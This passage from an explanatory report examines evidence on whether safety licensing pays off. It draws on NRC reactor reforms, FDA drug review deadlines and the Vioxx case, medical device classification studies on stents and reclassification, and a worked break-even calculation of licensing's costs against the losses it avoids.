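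The NRC may change its rules further. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer. In September, the NRC proposed looser rules for both existing and new plants.

There is no evidence yet on how the reforms affect safety, because no reactor licensed under the new rules is running. A prediction based on Benson's result would be unreliable, because the old reviews ran alongside construction and many new designs differ from the reactors Benson studied. That prediction would be 83% more incident reports if the review were cut from 82 months to 18.

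The first evidence will be faster approvals, which show only that the NRC is meeting its deadlines. Incident reports from the new reactors will take years to accumulate, and disasters are too rare to be used to measure a change in risk. If 50 new reactors each ran for ten years without a core melt, the yearly risk per reactor could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, 20 times the NRC's estimate from the 1980s.

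## Medicines

Drug licensing is easier to study than aircraft licensing in one respect, because the speed of review has changed sharply. In 1992 the United States gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing new drugs and money to hire more reviewers, so researchers can check whether faster reviews increased the number of dangerous drugs approved. They can also estimate what patients gained by getting good drugs sooner, which accident statistics leave out.

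### From the first trial to follow-up after sale

An American company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, describe the three phases of trials that follow. In Phase I, the company gives the drug to 20–80 healthy volunteers to look for immediate dangers and see how the body handles it. In Phase II, it studies 100–130 patients to look for the right dose and early signs that the drug works. In Phase III, it usually studies more than 1,000 patients to test more thoroughly whether the drug works and what its rarer side effects are. The company then applies for approval, which covers particular diseases and the exact wording of the label. Doctors may legally prescribe the drug for other diseases.

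The trials and review together take 6.6 to 13 years. Only 8% of the drugs that companies ask to test on people reach the market, but the FDA approves 90% of those that get through Phase III and apply. Most drugs therefore drop out before the final decision. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). It also issued 19 refusal letters that year, concerning 18 new drugs, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation*.

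Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of 1,000 patients has a fatal reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean 3,000 deaths if a million people took the drug. The FDA therefore collects reports of suspected side effects after approval and can require further studies. If a danger emerges, it can withdraw approval or add a boxed warning, the most serious kind, to the label.

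### Two ways to be wrong

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good or by keeping a good drug from patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, point out that the timing of the decision also matters. Each month of review deprives patients of a good drug or protects them from a bad one.

Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine would each save 200 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Six more months of review would delay the nine good drugs, and 900 people would die as a result. The review would still be worthwhile if it were certain to catch the bad drug, because it would save 1,000 lives, but with only an even chance of catching it, it would save 500 on average and do more harm than good.

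Doctors can sometimes identify the people a bad drug has harmed, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived earlier. A regulator that fears blame therefore tends to be too slow to approve drugs, as in Malladi's model of a regulator judged in hindsight.

### The 1962 law

Congress first required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within 180 days. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress barred companies from selling a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and let the FDA change their plans for testing them.

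The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known assessment of the 1962 law in 1973. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen from about 40 before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to the law.

To find out what patients had gained in return, Peltzman compared the growth in market share of drugs launched before and after 1962. If useless drugs had been common before the law, doctors should have abandoned many of them with experience, and drugs launched later should have held their sales better. Peltzman found little sign of this and concluded that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

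New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, when the United States began requiring proof that drugs worked. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet have this requirement, although the fall was larger in the United States. Part of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the new law. Thalidomide might also have made companies more cautious even if the law had not changed.

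Sales are a doubtful measure of whether a drug works, because many patients recover without treatment and a doctor may credit a useless drug for years. When the FDA reviewed products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it classed 1,051 of 3,443 as ineffective. Several products could contain the same ingredient, so the share of useless drugs among those Peltzman studied may have been different, but the result is hard to reconcile with his finding that the law prevented little waste. His data also covered less than a decade after the law, which is too short to show how often stricter review prevents a disaster like thalidomide.

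The law may also have changed which drugs companies chose to develop. Ramachandran (2025) argued in testimony to a Senate committee that the FDA's influence on research matters more than its role in giving patients access to new treatments. A count of new drugs would miss that benefit because it weights useful and useless drugs equally.

### Deadlines and safety problems

By the 1980s, critics of the FDA complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve the rest. Under the user-fee law of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 by 2004. In return, the FDA must review nine in ten applications on time. The deadline for a standard drug was originally 12 months and became ten in 1997. The deadline is six months for a priority drug, which offers a significant improvement on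 existing treatments. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing an application, but if it misses too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the law, approvals had not surged in the sixth month.

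They then compared outcomes for 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning. Both estimates are imprecise because these events are rare. Their standard errors are compatible with odds ratios from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings. In 2008, Carpenter and two other colleagues had reported more safety problems among such drugs, using data from a shorter period.

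Rushed labels could explain the result. The FDA usually settles a drug's label at the end of the review, and its staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them hurry this work. A drug can then reach the market with the wrong dose or a missing warning on its label, even if the FDA was right to approve it. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers less often once it had deadlines.

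Alternatively, the drugs approved just before deadlines may have been more dangerous to begin with. The researchers controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and got similar results when they matched comparable drugs. But they could not rule out differences their data did not record.

FDA staff disputed the 2008 findings, and some of them later tested the idea on other data. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that most of the easily measured facts about a review could not predict serious problems later. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the study covered more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. How close a drug's approval came to the deadline predicted neither withdrawals nor new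 boxed warnings. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and only 30 received new warnings, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

Other studies of the same period also disagree. Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no significant link between faster review and the number of serious side effects after allowing for other differences between drugs. In a study that RAPS also covered, Downing and colleagues (2017) looked at 222 drugs and found more safety problems with those approved close to the deadline.

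The best evidence that hurrying affects drug safety comes from deadlines not set by law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that American regulators made 15% of their approvals in December and regulators in Europe and Asia made 21% of theirs, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in East Asia. Drugs approved at these times had more reported side effects, including deaths.

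Companies did not seem to time their applications to benefit from a rushed December review, and the drugs approved that month were no more novel than others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to finish pending applications before a new period begins. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not observe how many lives the same approvals saved. If regulators are usually too cautious, hurrying could do more good than harm.

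None of these comparisons shows whether the 1992 law made drugs more dangerous overall. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have had worse reviews than others, but the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved every review. Philipson and colleagues found that about 2–3% of drugs were later withdrawn, whether they were approved before or after the law, with no significant difference in how soon they were withdrawn. They acknowledge that withdrawals are too rare for this to be a powerful test.

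### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson and colleagues also tried to compare the benefit of speed with the harm from less careful review. They calculated the benefit in three steps:

1. They estimated how long each review would have taken without the law. Approval times for 662 drugs had already been falling by about 2% a year, and the law sped up that fall by 6–7 percentage points a year at first and 3–4 points after 1997.
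2. They delayed the sales of 284 drugs by the time the law had saved, to see what the delay would have cost. Companies would have lost $11 billion in profit, and patients would have lost between $7 billion and $19 billion in benefits beyond what they paid. The range depends on how much of a drug's value the company captures in its price. After rounding, the total is $18–31 billion in 1992 dollars, at a discount rate of 3%.
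3. They divided that total by $100,000, a common value for a year of life, to get 180,000–310,000 life-years.

The study estimated the harm from nine drugs that companies had submitted under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons. The FDA's reporting system linked these drugs to 3,252 deaths. Comparing each patient's age with normal life expectancy gave a loss of about 56,000 life-years. The study called this an "extreme upper bound" because it assumes that the nine drugs helped nobody and that the FDA would never have approved any of them without the law.

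The gain is less certain than it looks, partly because the researchers converted it from a sum of money rather than counting patients who lived longer. At $300,000 per life-year, which they also considered, the gain falls to 60,000–103,000 life-years, while the loss stays at 56,000. Company profits make up $11 billion of the total, so the gain to patients alone would be about 70,000–190,000 life-years even at the lower value per life-year. The method also ignores substitution between drugs. If a new drug replaces one that is almost as good, getting it a year earlier helps patients much less than its sales suggest. On the other hand, the calculation excludes any benefit to patients abroad.

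The supposed upper bound is a bigger problem because it counts only reported deaths. Carpenter and colleagues describe "massive underreporting" in the same system. They found that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of side effects linked to a death, about 80 times the average number of deaths that Philipson and colleagues counted per drug. Multiple reports can concern one patient, and Carpenter and colleagues treat their figure as only suggestive, but the gap shows how much the result depends on how researchers use the reports. The bound also leaves out about 16,000 hospital stays that patients survived and all harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

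### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, shows that reported deaths can fall far short of the deaths a drug causes. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and Vioxx stayed on sale, with a revised label from 2002. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx. Ordinary reporting was poorly suited to detecting this danger because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one.

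Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 reported deaths from Vioxx and a loss of 21,815 life-years, or about 16 per death. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of the lower number were fatal, Vioxx alone would have caused 22,000 deaths and the loss of about 356,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of all the life-years Americans gained from faster reviews.

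However, the 1992 law did not cause most of that loss. Merck applied for approval in November 1998, well before the 2000 trial revealed the danger, so a slower review might have delayed Vioxx without stopping it. If the law brought approval forward by six months, it accounted for about a tenth of the time Vioxx was on sale, and so for roughly 36,000 of the life-years lost. The law could still have done more good than harm, but by an unknown margin.

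Vioxx is stronger evidence about what happens after approval. If Merck had withdrawn the drug after the 2000 trial, most of the harm would not have occurred. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss from 22,000 deaths would be $36 billion, about seven times the settlement. Merck also lost the drug's sales and much of its share value, but the gap between the settlement and the loss suggests that lawsuits alone gave drug companies too little reason to look for such dangers.

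### How often approved drugs run into trouble

Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA demand further studies of drugs already on sale and order changes to their labels. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these powers made a difference. It followed all 560 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019, half of them for at least 12 years. The FDA later took safety action on 130 of them, or 23.2%.

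Most of the actions behind that figure were warnings. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 14.5% of the medicines received a new or stronger boxed warning, 13.8% were the subject of a safety announcement and only 1.4% left the market for safety reasons. Some medicines had more than one kind of action. The total also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found actions for 69.2% of 52 cancer drugs, mainly because it included less serious warnings. Only 3.8% of those drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

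A rate like 23.2% cannot measure what licensing achieves, because the study covered only medicines that the FDA had licensed. It excludes the dangerous drugs that the FDA refused and those that companies dropped because they expected a refusal. The rate is also subject to detection bias, because better follow-up can raise it even while drugs are becoming safer.

The results before and after 2007 are just as hard to interpret. The FDA acted within five years on 20.7% of the medicines it had approved before the new powers took effect and 14.4% of those it approved afterwards, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among medicines with an action in that period, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The law was supposed to produce earlier warnings, but Doernberg and colleagues did not design their study to establish what caused the change. Drugs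 for rare diseases went much longer without an action, probably because problems are harder to detect when few patients take a drug.

### Should the standard of proof depend on the disease?

A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance of this. A stricter standard would let fewer useless drugs through, but it would also reject more good ones unless companies ran larger trials.

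Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that one standard cannot suit every disease. A patient with an untreatable cancer loses a great deal if the FDA rejects a drug that works, and may lose little by trying one that doesn't. For a mild illness, the side effects of a useless drug matter more. They propose choosing the standard that gives the lowest expected loss:

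Expected loss = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it × harm from approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from rejecting it)

Suppose half of the drugs tested work, and a trial at the usual standard misses 20% of them. Approving a useless drug costs 1,000 life-years. Rejecting a good one costs 10,000 life-years if the disease is deadly and 100 if it is mild. With trials of the same size, the standards compare as follows:

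| Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a good drug | Expected loss, deadly disease | Expected loss, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 1,592 life-years | 21 life-years |
| 2.5% | 20% | 1,013 | 23 |
| 25% | 2% | 209 | 126 |

The loosest of these standards is best for the deadly disease, and the strictest is best for the mild one by a small margin. Isakov and colleagues did a fuller calculation that used American data on the harm diseases cause and also let trial size vary. For pancreatic cancer, the best standard allowed a 24–28% chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of its patients, it allowed only 1.2–1.5%.

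The result depends heavily on what share of the tested drugs work. The 25% standard would let through a quarter of useless drugs. If half of the tested drugs worked, about 80% of those approved would work. If only one in ten did, 30% of approved drugs would work, compared with 78% under the usual standard. A looser standard could itself lower the share of tested drugs that work, because a company could profit from testing many unpromising ones. Patients might also take a useless drug instead of a better treatment, or refuse to join a trial once they could get the drug without one.

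The FDA already varies its demands somewhat. Its reviewers start by considering how serious the disease is and what treatments exist, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. Under accelerated approval, the agency can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before a company has shown that patients live longer.

This approach works only if the FDA acts quickly when a drug fails later tests. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases in which patients took such drugs for years. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after a further trial did not show that it extended lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale from 2011 until 2023, when the FDA withdrew its approval because a later trial had found no meaningful benefit.

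The FDA is now loosening its standard more generally. In December, Eglovitch (2025) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency would require one main trial by default instead of two. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The change may be smaller in practice, because the FDA already often accepted a single trial if other evidence supported it. Isakov and colleagues' argument would support the change for deadly diseases with no good treatment, but it suggests the agency should require more proof for milder ones.

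## Medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, where researchers can make two unusually direct comparisons. Europe has approved the riskiest devices on much less evidence than the United States, and doctors have used some of the same products under both systems. The FDA also sometimes moves a whole type of device into a class with lighter rules, so researchers can see what happens when it relaxes its requirements.

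### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk:

| Class | Examples | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressors, elastic bandages | Registration | – | 41% |
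| II | X-ray machines, infusion pumps | Proof that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million | 56% |
| III | Pacemakers, coronary stents | Approval based on clinical evidence | $75 million | 2% |

The costs Rogers cites are rough because they come from a survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported their own spending. Class III approval is a licence in the strictest sense. Class II review is weaker because the company compares its device with an older one and seldom has to run a clinical trial. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged this review insufficient to assure safety. Devices very different from existing ones generally start in Class III because nobody knows their risks yet.

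### What extra testing did for coronary stents

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. To sell a stent in the United States, a company generally has to show in a large randomised trial that the device is safe and effective. Under the European rules of 1993, the company went to one of more than 70 private certification bodies, which checked safety and performance but accepted smaller and simpler trials. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate whether the extra evidence required in the United States was worth the delay.

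Monthly data on stent prices and use from 372 American and 416 European hospitals cover 2004 to 2013. On average, 39 stents were on sale in Europe and 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later, or 17 months later for the newer, drug-coated kind. In return, American doctors knew more about the stents. Companies had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe, and the typical total number of trial patients was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe.

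European hospitals did not systematically record how patients fared with each stent, so Grennan and Town used the choice of stents to infer what doctors had learned. Only some of the stents on sale in Europe were in American trials at the time. If doctors learned from the trials, use of each stent tested in them should settle at a level that reflects its quality. Average use of these stents should also rise, because doctors are wary of a product they are unsure about.

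Over two years, the variation in use among stents in American trials fell by more than half, and their average use, relative to the number of patients who got no stent, rose 2.7-fold. The other stents started with about as much variation, so there was about as much to learn about them, but they changed less. The difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant when measured only from the first month to the 24th, so this pattern is only suggestive on its own.

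Two more pieces of evidence support the learning explanation. Grennan and Town studied the balloons doctors use to widen arteries, for which American and European requirements were similar, and found no sign of learning. They also describe CoStar, a stent that looked promising in small early trials. Its European sales collapsed when the large American trial found it less effective than existing stents.

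To put a value on this information, they modelled how a doctor chooses a stent:

Value of a stent = expected quality − (r ÷ 2) × variance − effect of price + local preferences

The variance measures how unsure doctors are about the stent's quality, and r measures how much they dislike being unsure. Each round of testing reduces the variance. With their estimates, the variance after T months of an American trial is:

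Variance = 1 ÷ (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

The 10.4 represents what doctors know about stents in general, and the 18.8 is what European testing adds, which is worth almost 12 months of an American trial. The benefit of each further month shrinks as T grows:

| Testing before sale | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Share of examined patients who would get a stent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% |
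| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% |
| European, plus a 6-month American trial | 0.16 | 26.4% |
| European, plus 18 months | 0.13 | 29.0% |
| European, plus 30 months | 0.11 | 30.3% |

The first row is an extrapolation, because no company sold an untested stent in either market.

Grennan and Town then estimated the trial length that would maximise total surplus, defined as the benefit to patients and hospitals plus companies' profits, minus the cost of the trials. Longer trials delay good stents, and each extra month costs about $1.6 million, which may keep some stents off the market. The best length was 16–17 months beyond the European requirements, which would have raised total surplus by about 4–6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. The 17-month delay for drug-coated stents was close to it, while the ten-month average for all stents was a little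 short.

Europe would have gained less from stricter rules of its own, about 1–3%, because its doctors could already read the American results. If the United States had dropped its extra testing, Europe's surplus would have fallen by 6.4%. A simple comparison of the two regions therefore understates the benefit of American testing, because some of it goes to Europeans. The European Union then tightened its rules in 2017.

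The result depends heavily on how much stents differ in quality. If quality had varied half as much, testing beyond the European level would have been worth almost nothing, and if it had varied twice as much, the extra testing would have raised total surplus by 10–13%. The result also depends on how little doctors learned about a stent after it went on sale. If hospitals had collected results as informative as a trial's at no extra cost, the best policy would have been to rely on those results instead of the additional trials.

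Both regions required safety tests, so the study measures only the value of better evidence about how well stents work. There is little evidence on the value of basic safety review. Consultants found no difference in recalls between devices sold in Europe and those sold in the United States. The FDA replied with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved but the FDA had not, four of which caused significant harm. But the FDA chose the 12, so they do not show how often Europe approved dangerous devices.

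### What happens when the FDA relaxes its rules

Rogers studied the opposite change, moves to a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear contact lenses and implants that fuse vertebrae. In 1996 and 1998 it moved dozens of simpler types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Rogers left out moves that companies had requested, because a company might ask when it already had a new product coming.

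The method is a "stacked" difference-in-differences. Rogers set each reclassified type against similar types that had not moved, and then combined these separate comparisons to estimate one average effect, β:

Outcome = device-type effect + year effect + β × (1 once the type has moved, otherwise 0) + error

The device-type effect accounts for lasting differences between devices, and the year effect for changes that affect all the devices in a comparison. Keeping the comparisons separate matters because device types moved in different years. A pooled estimate could use types that had already moved as the benchmark for later ones, and it would be biased if the earlier moves were still having an effect.

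Rogers used three sets of comparison devices. Some had similar figures before the move, some treated similar conditions, and some changed class only later. Extended-wear contact lenses, for example, stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. The groups had not been drifting apart in the decade before the moves. Rogers's preferred comparison, with devices that had similar earlier figures, gives these results:

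| Yearly figure per device type | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (not significant) | $147 | −27% |
| Reported hospital stays | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.4 (borderline) |

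Moving devices from Class III to Class II increased innovation. Companies submitted about four times as many new devices as before, and later patents received more citations. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most, so strict review had apparently held back newcomers the most.

Moving device types from Class II to Class I had smaller effects, but the price of procedures fell by about 27%. Rogers describes the fall as 32%, which is a difference in logarithms. The price data cover only 15 of the device types that moved to Class I, many of them laboratory tests.

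The safety results are less clear. After device types moved from Class III to Class II, total serious events rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Reported hospital stays did rise significantly in the preferred comparison. Many more devices were on sale by then, so these increases may reflect greater use. Rogers could link too few of these types to medical procedures to check this. With only 12 types, the data are compatible with both no increase and a considerable increase in the risk per patient.

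Serious events fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers estimates that hospital stays were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. But the estimated fall is 1.8 reported hospital stays a year for a device type that had only 0.14, so most of it must reflect an increase among the comparison devices that the reclassified devices did not share. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first of these moves took place. Recorded events were therefore rising generally, and detection bias could account for part of the result.

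Rogers checked this in several ways. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, as did events per procedure where the data allowed that calculation. Recalls eventually fell by about half, although the gap opened only about seven years after the moves. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the devices did not become more dangerous, but weaker evidence that they became much safer.

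Rogers also estimates that a move from Class II to Class I is worth about $53 million a year per device type. Nearly all of this is the value of new patents, after subtracting the 80% that comes at rivals' expense. However, the increase in patents was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. For a move from Class III to Class II, Rogers estimates $32 million in benefits from innovation and $10.9 million in harm, almost all of it from one additional death a year. The estimate of harm ranges from a saving of $3 million to a cost of $24 million.

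### Did lawsuits take the place of review?

Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to companies losing their compliance defence. The leading case on this defence is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had passed Class III review, and the Supreme Court held that federal law therefore barred the patient's claims. Congress had forbidden states to add their own safety requirements for devices, and the Court treated an award of damages under state law as such a requirement. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules.

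Many Class II devices had similar protection in the early 1990s, but Class I devices did not. When a device moved from Class II to Class I, its maker therefore no longer had to pass a review but faced a greater risk of liability. Devices that moved from Class III to Class II generally kept the protection, which would explain why their safety did not improve.

If this is right, judgement-proof companies should have responded least, and Rogers found this pattern. Among the largest third of companies, the chance of filing at least one patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150%. Smaller companies responded less, and serious events involving their devices fell less. All of these companies were publicly traded, so the comparison leaves out the private start-ups that are most likely to be judgement-proof.

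In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers were already exposed to lawsuits, so the change removed premarket review without also removing much legal protection. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, but Rogers found no significant change in serious events, or in recalls for up to eight years. This supports the liability explanation and suggests that premarket review had done little to make these particular devices safer.

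In 1996, however, another Supreme Court ruling, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, weakened the protection of Class II devices from lawsuits, so companies whose devices moved in 1998 had already lost much of their defence. If that ruling made the companies more careful, their devices would have become safer even if the FDA had kept reviewing them. The gain in safety would then be an argument for liability but not for removing review. A more direct test would be whether Class III devices became more dangerous after *Riegel* protected their makers.

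Rogers's other explanation is technological maturity. Once doctors and engineers know how a type of device fails, reviewers have less left to discover. Rogers estimated the effect of each move separately and compared it with the age of the device type. On these estimates, moving a type from Class III to Class II increased the share of reports that were serious if the type was less than about 30 years old, and decreased it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years.

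These ages are too uncertain to use as legal thresholds. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, and the 63-year figure relies on a link with age that is only borderline significant. Maturity can explain why removing a review does no harm, but not why a device would become safer. Companies would need a new reason to take care, such as the threat of a lawsuit.

### What lawsuits do to new devices

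Relying on lawsuits can also slow the introduction of new devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. It examined large groups of lawsuits that federal courts had combined because many patients blamed the same device. While such litigation was under way, typically for about seven years, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of that type to the FDA in any given year.

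The slowdown may be partly due to patients' lawyers being able to present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A company could then delay a safer version while patients keep using the old one. But the slowdown did not spread to the company's other types of device, its patenting did not fall, and new submissions recovered within about two years of the litigation's end. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries than earlier ones. This is some evidence that lawsuits improve safety, although a company that faced thousands of claims over an unusually bad device would probably have made a safer one next anyway.

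Galasso and Luo also found that litigation depends on information that the regulator collects. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device file some adverse-event reports in an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but additional hidden reports did not. A government that replaced review with liability and also stopped collecting and publishing reports could therefore weaken liability as well.

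### Where review seems to matter most

The stent and reclassification studies reach different conclusions about strict review largely because they examine different products. It took a large trial to tell how good a new stent was, and doctors learned almost nothing about its quality from using it. Hospital beds, by contrast, fail in familiar ways, and the FDA had picked device types with good safety records to move to Class I. Premarket testing is therefore most valuable when a product is risky and its quality is uncertain. Liability can do more to prevent harm when people understand how the product fails, victims can trace their injuries to it and the maker can pay.

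The age of a device type is an imperfect guide to which case applies. More than 80% of the types now in Class III are over 30 years old, and Rogers thinks many of them could have lighter rules. But a new model of an old type can be uncertain. The stents in Grennan and Town's data were second-generation or later, and the best policy still required well over a year of extra trials. Some makers of such devices would also be too small to pay for a serious failure, so Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance.

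Neither study includes a new and dangerous device that faced no safety review at all. European stents had passed safety tests, and even Class I devices remained subject to registration, reporting and recalls. The closest example is the American market before 1976, where the Dalkon Shield went on sale, but the adverse-event data that Rogers used begin in 1992.

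## Subtracting what licensing costs

Rogers put both the benefits and the harm of lighter device rules into dollars. Few other studies of licensing value both sides, so an estimate of what a regime saves usually has to combine results from several sources:

Net saving = losses avoided − compliance − administration − delay − lost competition − displaced harm

Compliance costs are what firms spend on tests, equipment and paperwork that they would not have bought otherwise. FDA requirements for the riskiest medical devices cost $75 million on average, but that includes some testing companies would have done without a licence. Administrative costs are what the authority spends on its work. Delay postpones the product's benefits, which researchers can express in life-years for medicines. Licensing also reduces competition when it keeps out firms with cheaper or better products. Displaced harm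 is the harm caused by whatever people use instead of the licensed product.

### A worked example

Suppose an unlicensed industry has a disaster every 50 years on average, and each one costs society $20 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a year. Licensing halves the frequency of disasters, which saves $200 million a year, but it costs $80 million a year in compliance and $70 million a year in delay. If the other costs are negligible, the net saving is $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, saving that much every year forever is worth about $1.7 billion today.

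That result assumes that licensing prevents half of the disasters. If it prevents only 30%, it avoids $120 million of losses a year and leaves society $30 million a year worse off. Licensing breaks even at a 37.5% reduction, which is its yearly cost of $150 million divided by the yearly expected loss of $400 million.

Nobody could measure the true reduction in such an industry. Two copies of it, one licensed and one not, would take about 2,300 years to produce the 68 disasters needed to detect a halving. The break-even figure makes the problem easier, because an analyst only has to judge whether the reduction exceeds 37.5%. Existing studies aren't enough to judge even that. Port inspections seem to cut shipping losses by 20–29%, and random workplace inspections cut injuries by less than 10%, but a whole licensing regime could do more than inspections alone.

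Break-even analysis is most useful when the break-even point is very low or very high. If licensing cost $20 million a year, it would have to prevent only 5% of disasters to break even, and if it cost $380 million, it would have to prevent 95%. In those cases, most people could agree on whether licensing is worth the money without agreeing on the exact share of disasters it prevents.

The net saving also changes with other assumptions:

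| Assumption | Losses avoided a year | Costs a year | Net saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| One disaster in ten costs $200 billion | $380 million | $150 million | $230 million |
| The same, but licensing prevents only the smaller disasters | $180 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| Firms' own accounts, if a disaster can cost a firm at most $2 billion | $20 million | $150 million | −$130 million |

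A heavier tail strengthens the case for licensing only if licensing prevents the largest disasters. When one disaster in ten costs $200 billion, the average cost rises to $38 billion and the break-even reduction falls to about 20%. But if licensing halved the smaller disasters and made the largest ones 10% more frequent, society would lose a net $10 million a year. Wheatley and colleagues raised a similar possibility for nuclear power.

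The firms lose $130 million a year because they pay for precautions that mostly protect other people. They would therefore oppose a regime that benefits society, unless they could pass the cost on to customers. Established firms might welcome the regime if it kept out rivals, so the industry's support or opposition is a poor guide to the net saving.

A higher discount rate makes the regime less valuable, but it does not turn a gain into a loss if the costs and savings start together. At 7%, a net gain of $50 million a year forever is worth $714 million. Costs often start before savings, for instance when the rules cover only new plants. If disasters become rarer only after five years, the regime is worth about $750 million at 3% but has a net loss of about $106 million at 7%.

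### Fees, delay and lost competition

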